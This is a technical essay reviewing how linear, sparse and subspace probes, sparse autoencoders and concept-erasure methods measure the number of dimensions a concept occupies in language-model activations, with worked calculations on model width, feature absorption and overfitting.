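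They also produced absorption in a setting where every concept has exactly one direction. They generated data from four artificial features with perpendicular directions and trained a four-feature SAE on it. When the artificial features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When the second artificial feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present, and its feature for the second pointed along the sum of both directions.

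Training favors absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty. In this experiment the first feature is present in 25% of the inputs and the second in 5%. If the SAE represents them separately, their average total activity is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. With full absorption it is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25, or 0.27 if the SAE must keep every direction at length one. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a remedy, proves for a pair of features that Top-K training favors absorption just as an L1 penalty does, because absorption uses one of the K allowed active features instead of two.

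To detect an absorbed concept, a probe needs the main feature and all the specific features that replace it in some cases. The sentences in Mueller and colleagues' experiment may well encourage absorption. A word such as "sorcerer" implies the fantasy domain just as "short" implies an initial S, so an SAE can activate fewer features by using a feature for the word in place of one for the domain.

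Some of the features may also reflect how the SAE was trained more than how the model represents anything. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE that used 593 features for a single direction in activation space, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. They also report a control by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.69 on detecting concepts with one feature, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. With five features the gap was larger, between 3.0% and 7.9% of the trained SAE's score. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that training makes features work better together but doesn't necessarily make each one better. Weak single features are therefore common in SAEs, so finding one is little evidence about any particular concept.

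Extra features can also help simply by averaging out noise. Suppose each feature has a correlation of 0.60 with the label and they all measure the same thing. By the formula above, the average of ten such features has a correlation of 0.92 if their noise is independent. If 30% of the noise variance is common to all of them, the correlation is 0.78 with ten features and cannot exceed 0.81 however many are added. Shared noise therefore produces a plateau even though no feature adds a new aspect of the concept.

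Finally, the concept may have several dimensions, but even then the number of features at the plateau may not equal the number of dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that an SAE can capture a curved concept with a small group of features that span it or with many features that each cover one region. Shi and colleagues report that the scores in their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B levelled off far beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied. A plateau at ten features could therefore come from a concept with two or three dimensions.

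One could tell these explanations apart by checking which sentences activate each of the ten features. Split features activate on different sentences, whereas features that average out noise activate on the same ones. Counting the independent directions among the ten features would not be enough, because the feature for "short" also carries the word's meaning, so its direction differs from that of "starts with S" even if the concept has only one direction.

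### How many directions a linear readout can use

A linear probe needs at most K − 1 directions to choose between K values of a concept. The probe computes a score for each value, and its choice depends only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting the first value's weights from every value's weights therefore changes no predictions. The first value's weights become zero, which leaves at most K − 1 directions. For the concepts that Mueller and colleagues used, the limit is one direction each for voice and tense, two for sentiment and three for domain. Seven directions are thus enough for a linear readout of all four concepts, fewer than the about ten features at which the curve for a single label levels off.

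In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found the same limit for concept erasure, which means changing activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect a concept. They prove that linear probes cannot achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function (such as the one logistic regression minimises), exactly when every value of the concept has the same average activation vector. Equal averages are enough because a convex loss cannot rise on average when each prediction is replaced by the average prediction for all sentences with the same value. Since the probe is linear, this average is its prediction for those sentences' average activation vector. If that vector is the same for every value, the averaged prediction is a constant guess, and its loss is no higher than the probe's.

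Making these averages equal is therefore enough to erase the concept. The K differences between these averages and the overall average add up to zero when weighted by how often each value occurs, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. With two values, they span only the direction from one average to the other. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that separate the averages, and reverses the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear method achieves the same erasure with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

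For a yes-or-no label such as "domain is science", a rank-one change thus removes everything logistic regression could learn, no matter how many coordinates or features a budget curve takes to flatten. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states this two-value case explicitly and adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when its averages for the two classes are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for past-tense sentences, while for present-tense ones it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five sixths of a balanced set correctly.

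### Why repeated projection finds many directions all the same

Results from an older erasure method appear to contradict the limit of K − 1 directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes from the data the direction that classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. When they applied it to gender in GloVe word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace.

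*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains why INLP takes so many rounds. A classifier's direction is generally not the direction from one group's average to the other's. The classifiers in INLP were support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two groups. If the groups are separable, only the points at their edges determine the classifier's direction. Removing that direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, and the next classifier finds it.

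Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates, that past tense adds 4 to both, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best probe gives the less noisy first coordinate 16 times the weight of the second and is right 98% of the time. Removing the probe's direction leaves almost only the second coordinate, and a new probe trained on what remains is still right 68% of the time. INLP would therefore count two directions, although tense is a single shift along (1, 1). Removing (1, 1) instead makes the average activations for the two tenses equal in one step, and if the noise is bell-shaped, no linear probe can then do better than guessing.

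In the experiments of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, one projection along the difference between the averages did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP also had some side effects that looked like improvements to the embeddings, such as better agreement with human ratings of word similarity. They got the same side effects by adding random projections after their single projection, which suggests that many of the directions INLP removes have no special connection to gender.

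Belrose and colleagues also compared the methods on part of speech, a concept with many values. With 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the embeddings of BERT, a language model from Google. INLP removed 18 dimensions per round, or 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. The language models they tested depend heavily on the few directions that LEACE removes. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69.

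INLP measures redundancy by counting the perpendicular directions that each contain some information about a label. This does not rule out nonlinear information. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP.

### Where a curve counts as flat

The figure of "about ten" depends on the rule for calling a curve flat, even when it is read only as a count of coordinates or features. Mueller and colleagues look for the point where larger budgets begin to bring diminishing improvements, but they do not set a threshold. In the idealised example with one direction, returns diminish from the second coordinate on. Chanin and colleagues do set a threshold when they count split features. They keep adding features as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, a value they chose after seeing that clear cases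 of splitting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1.

The following table applies a rule of this kind, with correlation in place of F1, and several others to the idealised curve for d = 512 and D = 7:

| The curve counts as flat when | Budget |
|---|---|
| the next coordinate adds less than 0.03 | 5 |
| the next coordinate adds less than 0.01 | 11 |
| the correlation reaches 80% of the full probe's | 9 |
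| the correlation reaches 90% of the full probe's | 22 |
| the correlation reaches 95% of the full probe's | 47 |
| the correlation reaches 99% of the full probe's | about 155 |

The result also depends on how far apart the two groups of sentences are. Under the 95% rule, the budget is about 135 for D = 3, 47 for D = 7 and 12 for D = 14. By this measure, a concept appears to have fewer dimensions when the model represents it more strongly, even though it has exactly one in all three cases.

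## Comparing models with different hidden sizes

Mueller and colleagues tentatively suggest that sparse probes on raw coordinates do better in Pythia-70M than in Gemma-2-2B because ten coordinates are a larger share of Pythia's activation vector. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, part of the difference comes from counting the budget in coordinates and is not evidence that the two models represent tense or sentiment differently. A short calculation shows how large this effect could be.

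### The same direction in a narrow model and a wide one

Pythia has a hidden size of 512 and Gemma has one of 2,304, so a budget of ten coordinates is a budget ratio (k/d) of 1.95% in Pythia and 0.43% in Gemma. A probe needs 45 coordinates in Gemma to match the ratio that ten give in Pythia.

Now place the idealised concept from the previous section, with one direction v and a distance of D = 7 between the two groups of sentences, in both models. By the formula derived there, the correlation depends only on D and on s, the share of v's squared length that falls on the probe's coordinates. If v points in a random direction, its ten largest entries hold about 14% of the squared length when d is 512, but only about 4% when d is 2,304. The average correlations are:

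| Coordinates the probe may use | d = 512 | d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| all | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With ten coordinates, the probe classifies 90% of the sentences correctly in the narrow model and 77% in the wide one, even though the concept has one direction and the same strength in both models and the full probes do equally well. Hidden size alone can therefore cause a large gap at k = 10.

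For a random direction, s depends almost entirely on the ratio k/d. The entries of v follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the fraction of entries larger than, say, two standard deviations is the same at any width. Write q for k/d, t for the number of standard deviations that a fraction q of the entries exceed in size, and φ(t) for the height of the standard bell curve at t. Then

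s ≈ q + 2tφ(t),

which contains d only through q. For q = 1.95%, t is about 2.3 and s is about 0.14 in either model. Forty-five coordinates in the wide model accordingly give a correlation of 0.80, against 0.79 for ten in the narrow one.

The budget at which the curve counts as flat grows in the same proportion. With a threshold of 95% of the full probe's correlation, the narrow model needs 47 coordinates and the wide one about 210. Someone who read these budgets as the concept's dimension would conclude that the concept is more than four times as complex in the larger model.

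### How evenly concepts spread over coordinates

Equal ratios give equal scores only if directions are oriented similarly relative to the coordinate axes in both models. Trained transformers can violate this condition because a few coordinates of the residual stream often have much larger values than the rest. If one such coordinate accounts for a fifth of a concept's squared length, a probe on that coordinate alone reaches a correlation of 0.84 under the assumptions above, whether the hidden size is 512 or 2,304.

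Outliers can also distort the choice of coordinates. A coordinate with values 100 times larger needs a weight 100 times smaller to have the same effect on the logit. A ranking by absolute weight can therefore place an informative outlier near the bottom, unless the researcher first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If one model has more extreme outliers than the other, the same selection method may work less well for that model.

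Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how widely real concept vectors spread over coordinates. They built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception or warmth and coldness. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing each side, and the vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories. To measure the spread of a vector v, they used the participation ratio,

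PR(v) = (Σ v_i²)² / Σ v_i⁴.

A concept vector's effective number of coordinates is 1 if a single coordinate holds the whole vector and n if n coordinates hold equal parts of it. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the median over all concepts was in the hundreds. Ten coordinates therefore hold only a small part of a typical concept vector, as the budget-ratio explanation requires.

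A typical concept vector is spread less evenly across dimensions than a random direction. With hidden size d, a random direction has a participation ratio of about d/3, because the fourth power of a normally distributed variable averages three times the square of its variance. That is about 1,365 for Qwen and Llama, which have a hidden size of 4,096, and about 1,195 for Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584. The median for concept vectors is in the hundreds.

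A single large coordinate could explain the difference. If one of 4,096 coordinates holds 5% of the squared length and the rest are random, the participation ratio falls from 1,365 to about 320, and the correlation for a budget of ten rises from 0.50 to 0.69 in the idealised example with D = 7. Even a modest outlier can therefore offset much of a wide model's disadvantage.

When Scherbakov and colleagues built two vectors for the same concept from separate halves of the stories, the vectors' cosine similarity was at least 0.99, so random error adds little to the measured spread. But these vectors are differences of averages, and a probe would give less weight to noisy coordinates. All the models they measured have between 8 and 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether concepts in a model as narrow as Pythia-70M spread over proportionally fewer coordinates.

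### Concept strength, depth and training

A weaker concept would also produce a gap at ten coordinates. In the idealised model with d = 512, lowering D from 7 to 3.9 reduces the correlation at k = 10 from 0.79 to 0.59, the same drop as widening the model to d = 2,304 causes. A concept with D = 12.6 in the wide model would match the narrow model's score at k = 10.

The full probes can distinguish the two explanations. If only the width differs, their correlation is 0.96 in both models, whereas with D = 3.9 the full probe's correlation is only 0.89. The comparison requires correlations rather than accuracies, because a full probe is already right 97% of the time at D = 3.9. The full probes of Mueller and colleagues were close to 100% accurate in both models, which still allows a considerable difference in strength.

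The two models also differ in depth, so the middle layer is layer 3 of 6 in Pythia but layer 13 of 26 in Gemma. A concept vector can measure different things at such different depths. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues compared each token's reading along a concept vector with how strongly the current and earlier words favour one side of the pair. The correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output, while the correlation with earlier words rose until around layer 12. Pythia's third layer may therefore reflect individual words such as "praised" more directly than Gemma's thirteenth. This is a guess, since the measurements come from a third model, but it would give Pythia an advantage in a test on short sentences full of words that strongly favour one side.

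Training can matter even when the hidden size is the same. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) tested how well language models represent 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and modular arithmetic, regardless of how they are written. Each concept appears in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps, with three examples of each, making 324 texts. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the concepts in one form and tested it on another. Its accuracy was 60.3% in Mistral-7B and 53.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Both models have 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. Yuan and Su suggest that the gap comes from differences in training data. Gemma and Pythia differ in both training data and width, so comparing only those two models cannot separate the effects.

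The SAE results give some support to the width explanation. Most SAE curves begin to flatten near ten features in both models, although the dictionaries differ greatly in size. The Top-K SAEs keep 128 features active, and Mueller and colleagues report that 97.6% of features are zero for Pythia and 99.4% for Gemma, which implies dictionaries of roughly 5,000 and 21,000 features. Ten features are thus about 0.2% of one dictionary and 0.05% of the other. An SAE learns its own directions and doesn't have to use the model's axes, so there is no reason to expect a probe to need a fixed share of its features. Gemma falls behind mainly on raw coordinates, which fits the idea that the tilt of its directions is the cause. The evidence is loose, because the figure of ten is estimated by eye and the ReLU SAEs in Gemma are an exception.

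### Earlier results on model size

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied how the number of neurons a probe needs for a feature changes with model size. They probed seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. The features came from ten collections, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, so a probe needed fewer neurons.

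This is the opposite of what the comparison between Pythia-70M and Gemma suggests, even though greater width should have been a disadvantage here too. Each MLP has 2,048 neurons in the smallest of the seven models and 16,384 in the largest, so any fixed budget covers one-eighth the share of neurons in the largest. The difference lies in where the two studies probed. In an MLP, a feature can have its own neuron, and it then needs a budget of one at any width. Mueller and colleagues' comparison uses residual coordinates, which have no privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparsity is therefore not to be expected there, apart from possible quirks of the training process. The share of coordinates that a budget covers can thus matter in the residual stream, though it need not in an MLP.

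The average also combines several patterns. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, others split into finer features as the models grew, and many stayed the same or changed irregularly. Splitting can make a larger model look worse on a broad label. If a small model has one neuron for French text and a large one has separate neurons for French news and French novels, a probe for "French" needs a larger budget in the large model. A comparison based on four concepts, such as the one between Pythia and Gemma, could therefore favor either model depending on which concepts the researchers chose.

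### Counting components instead of coordinates

Yuan and Su used a count that does not depend on the axes. They averaged the activations for each of their 18 concepts over all forms and examples, which gave 18 points in activation space. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the points vary along them. They projected all 324 texts onto the first k components, for k from 1 to 17, and checked whether texts about the same concept lay closer together than texts about different ones.

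Their score is a rank correlation between the distances and an ideal pattern, in which the distance is 0 for two texts about the same concept and 1 otherwise:

| Components | GPT-2 XL (d = 1,600) | Qwen2.5-3B (2,048) | Qwen2.5-7B (3,584) | Mistral-7B (4,096) | Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.271 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.261 | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
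| 5 | 0.291 | 0.341 | 0.356 | 0.351 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 0.310 | 0.354 | 0.365 | 0.364 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.357 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.368 |
| 17 | 0.323 | 0.363 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.374 |

The curves level off at eight to ten components in all five models, although the widest model has more than two and a half times the hidden size of the narrowest. Yuan and Su conclude that the shared representation of reasoning is "genuinely low-dimensional". One would expect the plateau to stay in place if the count does not depend on the axes. It is less certain that the plateau reflects a dimension of the concepts, because the number of concepts limits the result in two ways.

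Once their average has been subtracted, 18 points span at most 17 dimensions, so the sweep would have to end at 17 even if the model gave every concept its own perpendicular direction. If the concepts were also equally far apart, ten components would hold 10/17, or 59%, of the variance between concepts. Yuan and Su measured 85–87%, so the concepts share directions. Some of this sharing may reflect the choice of concepts, which come from only five domains, such as arithmetic and logic.

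Second, the score has a maximum well below 1. Each text shares its concept with 17 of the other 323 texts, a proportion of p = 0.053. The rank correlation between distances and a yes-or-no pattern is at most √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.387 here. The four larger models reach 92–95% of this maximum with ten components, so further components could raise their scores only slightly. GPT-2 XL levels off lower, at about 0.32, so the maximum is not the only reason the scores level off. PCA also orders components by variance, so later ones change the distances between texts less and less.

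To test the components on new concepts, Yuan and Su computed them from nine of the concepts and scored them on the other nine, obtaining 0.28 for GPT-2 XL, 0.31 for Llama and 0.33 for Mistral. The maximum with nine concepts is 0.53. By the same formula, these scores mean that two texts about the same concept are closer together than two about different concepts 76–81% of the time. For the concepts used to compute the ten components, the figure is 91–98% in the same three models. The components therefore partly carry over to new concepts, but they fit the original 18 much better. A larger collection of concepts would show whether the plateau stays at ten or moves up.

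Scherbakov and colleagues also found a number near ten, but for a different quantity. They used the participation ratio to measure how many directions the full set of 1,036 concept vectors in Qwen3-8B mainly occupies, and got 10.3. They point out that this is not a cutoff, since four directions account for half of the total squared length but it takes 46 to reach 90%. Because each concept in this set has exactly one vector, the figure of 10.3 describes how much the concepts overlap with one another, not how many directions each one needs.

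### Whether the score favours wide models

The MCC could favour wide models for a statistical reason. With more coordinates to choose from, the best one is more likely to match the label by luck. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined this problem, and three of them also worked on the paper by Mueller and colleagues. They replaced the representation with random numbers, for which a good score should be close to 0. With n samples, the correlation between a random coordinate and a label varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is then roughly

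√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. In their experiments, random numbers reached an MCC of 0.83 when m was half of n. They advise against trusting the MCC once m/n exceeds about 0.1.

Mueller and colleagues scored their probes on 1,007 test sentences, so m/n is 0.5 for Pythia and 2.3 for Gemma. Both ratios are far above the warning level, but the formula depends on log m and n, not on m/n. Joshi and colleagues list a value of 0.48 for a ratio of 0.5, which corresponds to m = 10 and n = 20. With 1,007 sentences, the formula gives only 0.11 for Pythia's 512 coordinates and 0.12 for Gemma's 2,304.

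Mueller and colleagues avoided even this small inflation by choosing the coordinates and features on the training sentences and using the test sentences only for scoring. A coordinate that matched the training labels by chance has an expected correlation of 0 with the test labels. Chance matches are also weak in such a large training set. After balancing, a label such as "domain is science" still has about 190,000 sentences, for which the formula gives less than 0.01 in both models. Inflation would also have helped Gemma, which has more coordinates, but Gemma did worse.

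In small studies that select coordinates and score the probe on the same data, a larger hidden size can seriously inflate the score. Suppose the activations of two models are pure noise and carry no information about a concept. For each model, a researcher uses 200 sentences to pick the ten coordinates that correlate most strongly with the concept's label, then fits a probe to them. On those same sentences, the probe's correlation with the label will be about 0.5 for a model with 512 coordinates and about 0.6 for one with 2,304, so the wider model will seem to represent the concept better.

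Joshi and colleagues also found a bias in the opposite direction. When they spread each quantity over two entries of the representation, the MCC was about 0.85. With ten entries per quantity, it fell to about 0.65 because the MCC matches each quantity with only one entry, even though the ten together still determined the quantity completely. If the SAE for a larger model has a longer dictionary and splits concepts more finely, its best single features will score lower for the same reason, even if the whole dictionary contains as much information.

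### Controls for a fair comparison

A single budget such as k = 10 is not enough to compare two models. Plotting each model's full curve against both k and k/d would show on which scale the curves match. If directions are spread evenly and the concepts are equally strong, the curves for raw coordinates should coincide on the k/d scale. Mueller and colleagues extended their curves to k = 50, just far enough to compare 10 coordinates in Pythia with 45 in Gemma at the same k/d.

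Comparing models from one family would remove many of the differences in training and design. The seven Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues used have hidden sizes from 512 to 4,096. For the idealised concept with D = 7, the correlation formula predicts the following values for ten residual coordinates:

| Model | Hidden size | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.79 |
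| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.50 |

The two models with a hidden size of 2,048 are especially useful because they differ in depth, with 16 layers in one and 24 in the other, but not in width. Width therefore could not explain a difference between their scores.

Researchers can test the role of the axes by multiplying every activation vector by the same random rotation matrix, then repeating the selection and probing. The full probe loses no accuracy, because its weights can rotate with the data, but any alignment between concepts and axes disappears. The drop from the original curve to the rotated one measures how much the alignment helped in that model. The gap that remains between two rotated models reflects their widths, the strength of the concepts and the structure of the noise. Rotation also spreads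 the noise of an outlier coordinate over all the others, so it is best to rescale the activations first to vary equally in all directions.

The baseline from random subspaces differs between models. On average, k coordinates picked at random from a model's d coordinates hold a share k/d of a direction's squared length. For ten coordinates in the idealised example, this gives a correlation of about 0.44 in the narrow model and 0.22 in the wide one. Scherbakov and colleagues saw a similar difference between models when they used concept vectors to counteract an attack that makes models comply with harmful requests. Random directions of the same strength achieved a third of the concept vectors' effect in Qwen3-8B, but only 6% of it in Llama-3.1-8B.

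A random subspace should also match the original in how much the activations vary along it. Yuan and Su replaced ten dimensions of the activation for one text with those from a text that expresses the same concept in another form, and checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Replacing their concept components kept 90–96% of these tokens, while replacing random directions kept about 99%. Random directions scored higher because they carry so little of the activation that replacing them changes almost nothing. A high score on this test is therefore informative only for directions that the model's output depends on.

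Shuffling the labels shows what score the procedure gives when there is nothing to find. The researcher has to repeat every step, including the choice of coordinates, because a wider model has more coordinates that could match the labels by chance. Mueller and colleagues include a randomly initialised SAE among their baselines, but this serves a different purpose, since random weights still preserve much of the information in the activations. With shuffled labels and 1,007 test sentences, correlations should mostly stay within 0.06 of zero in both models.

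## Subspace probes on yes-or-no concepts

A subspace probe first projects the activation vector onto r directions and then reads the concept from the resulting r numbers. The directions can point anywhere, so r, unlike a budget of coordinates, does not depend on the axes. With a yes-or-no label, however, a linear subspace probe still ends in one weighted sum, as a sparse probe does. If the r directions are the rows of a matrix P and the final weights are a, the score is

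a · (Ph) = (Pᵀa) · h,

which reads a single direction of the activation space whatever r is. A score that rises with r therefore shows only that the method needs several components to build a good direction. To show that a concept occupies more than one direction, researchers need either a nonlinear readout or the same concept in several contexts.

### Whether an answer is correct

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) swept r in probes for whether an answer is correct. They tested 11 models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion), on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave each model a question with a correct or an incorrect answer and probed the residual stream at the last token. They kept all answers to the same question together in either the training set or the test set.

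To find the directions, they used partial least squares (PLS). PLS picks the direction whose readings have the largest covariance with the label, subtracts whatever that direction accounts for from the activations, and repeats the search on the remainder. A probe then reads the label from the first r of these components. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For seven of the models, the results were:

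| Model | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 8 | r = 32 | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.813 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 0.92 |
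| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.95 |

In all 11 models, performance peaks between 2 and 8 components and then declines. Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal has 2 to 8 dimensions. They rely mostly on the decline, arguing that extra dimensions would not hurt performance if correctness were spread over many directions.

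The rise from one component to the peak has a simpler explanation. Let a share p of the answers be correct, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activation vectors for correct and incorrect answers. The covariance between the reading h · w and the label is

p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) · w.

Among directions of length one, this is largest when w points along μ₁ − μ₀. The first PLS component for a yes-or-no label is therefore the difference of the class means, which doesn't account for noise shared between coordinates. Suppose correctness adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, and both contain the same noise with a standard deviation of 1. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so a one-component probe uses only that coordinate and gets an AUC of 0.76. With two components, the probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and gives an AUC of 1. The model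 stores correctness along one direction here and the best probe also reads one direction, but PLS needs two components only because these directions differ.

The full probe in the last column of the table, a logistic regression on all coordinates, supports this reading. It uses one direction, yet it scores higher than the best PLS probe in nine of the 11 models and about the same in the other two. The size of its lead is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives 0.754 for a linear probe on GPT-2, rather than 0.80.

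The decline is a sign of overfitting. The 32-component subspace contains the three-component one, so with unlimited labels its best probe could not do worse. With limited labels, the later components mostly fit noise in the training data, as Cho and colleagues also say. The decline would happen whether or not correctness had one dimension. The full probe uses all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 without the same drop, presumably because its L2 penalty keeps the weights on uninformative directions small.

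The position of the peak also varies between sweeps and datasets. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the peak was at 5 components in the main sweep and at 12 in a second sweep with a simpler procedure. In that second sweep, the same model peaked at 3 components on science questions (SciQ), 5 on fact checking (FEVER) and 2 on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). On these three datasets, a single component came within 0.015 of the peak.

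Some of the paper's other results favor a single direction. With eight PLS components, assigning each example to the class with the closer mean scored within 0.02 of logistic regression in all nine models tested. In Qwen2-7B, splitting each class into two clusters lowered the AUC by 0.024, and splitting it into three lowered it by 0.013. Giving each class its own spread, which allows a curved boundary, raised the AUC from 0.910 to 0.921, but this gain is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.037 between test folds. Cho and colleagues describe the difference between correct and incorrect answers as a mean shift, which has a single direction when there are two classes.

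### When the full probe is also one direction

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a single direction, the difference of class means, with a full probe. The label was whether a prompt calls for reasoning or for recalling a fact. Nabi took 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length and recorded the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, which has a hidden size of 1,024, at the end of each prompt. Both methods reached an AUC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75%, each at its best layer.

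Nabi infers that the remaining 1,023 dimensions add essentially nothing. But the full probe also reads only one direction, so it could not have revealed a second. The comparison tests whether the difference of class means works as well as a direction fitted by logistic regression, and even that is hard to judge when both scores are at the ceiling. A classifier that only counts words, giving rare ones more weight, got an AUC of 0.991 on the same prompts, so the two groups are easy to tell apart without a language model. The result would be stronger evidence on a task where the full probe made mistakes.

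Wu and Wei (2026) provide such a task in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They turned facts from Wikidata, an open database, into pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The probe has to tell true statements from false ones. The test statements involve different relations from the training statements, so a probe cannot succeed by learning, say, which military branches are common answers.

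A low-rank head replaced the usual linear probe in seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The head maps the activation vector to 4, 16 or 64 numbers and then to a score, and it was trained with ten label counts, from 32 to a million. In 201 of the 210 combinations of model, head size and label count, its AUC was within two seed errors of the linear probe's, a margin based on the variation between repeated runs. This is expected because a head of any rank reads a single direction and can differ from the linear probe only through the way it trains.

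Their nonlinear heads are more informative because a small neural network with one hidden layer can read several directions and combine them in ways that no weighted sum can. With a million labels, networks with 16, 64 and 256 hidden units changed the AUC by −0.003, −0.004 and −0.001 on average over 13 models, with a spread of about 0.01. The linear probe left room for improvement, with an AUC of only about 0.74 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. This is good evidence that one direction is enough to read truth from these activations, but it covers only affirmative statements and only the last token at one layer. A larger probe that reads every token at every layer raised the AUC by 0.08 in the smallest model.

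Wu and Wei also measured how many labels a probe needs, which helps explain the decline in the PLS curves. To get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, the last-token probe needed about 1,800 labels in the 0.5-billion-parameter model but 15 in the 72-billion one. Cho and colleagues had between 640 and 1,280 examples per dataset. From 3 to 32 components, the PLS probes' AUC fell by 0.137 in GPT-2, the smallest model, and by 0.012 in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest. Having too few labels for the small models would produce this pattern, although the two studies used different tasks.

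### Labels that depend on a product

Some yes-or-no labels need more than one direction. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested a standard example in which two properties, a and b, each have the value 1 or −1, and the answer is yes when they are equal. The yes cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the no cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to zero, so no weighted sum separates them, but the product ab does. When they placed two such properties in a 64-dimensional space, a linear probe was right 50% of the time, while a quadratic probe, which can also use squares and products of coordinates, was right every time.

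They then tried labels based on language. For subject–verb agreement, they applied 30 linear probes to a subject and 30 to a verb, and trained a second probe to predict from the 60 scores whether the two words agree in number. One version was linear, one could use all squares and products of the scores, and one could use only a single product of two weighted sums, along with a linear part. The AUCs were:

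| Model | Linear | All products | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The probe with all products can compute anything the probe with one product can, but it does worse because it overfits, with an AUC of at least 0.995 on the training data. As with PLS, a lower score from a more flexible probe is weak evidence about the concept.

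These figures are also weak evidence of how Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb of each pair from different sentences to stop the probe from recognising sentences, so the model never processed the two words together and had no agreement between them to represent. The experiment shows that number is readable at each word and that comparing two readings takes a product. The label in a second example, from safety monitoring, also combines two properties by definition, since it is yes if a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear probe on two scores, one for the risk of the prompt and one for refusal in the response, got an AUC of 0.906, and a probe with one product got 0.976.

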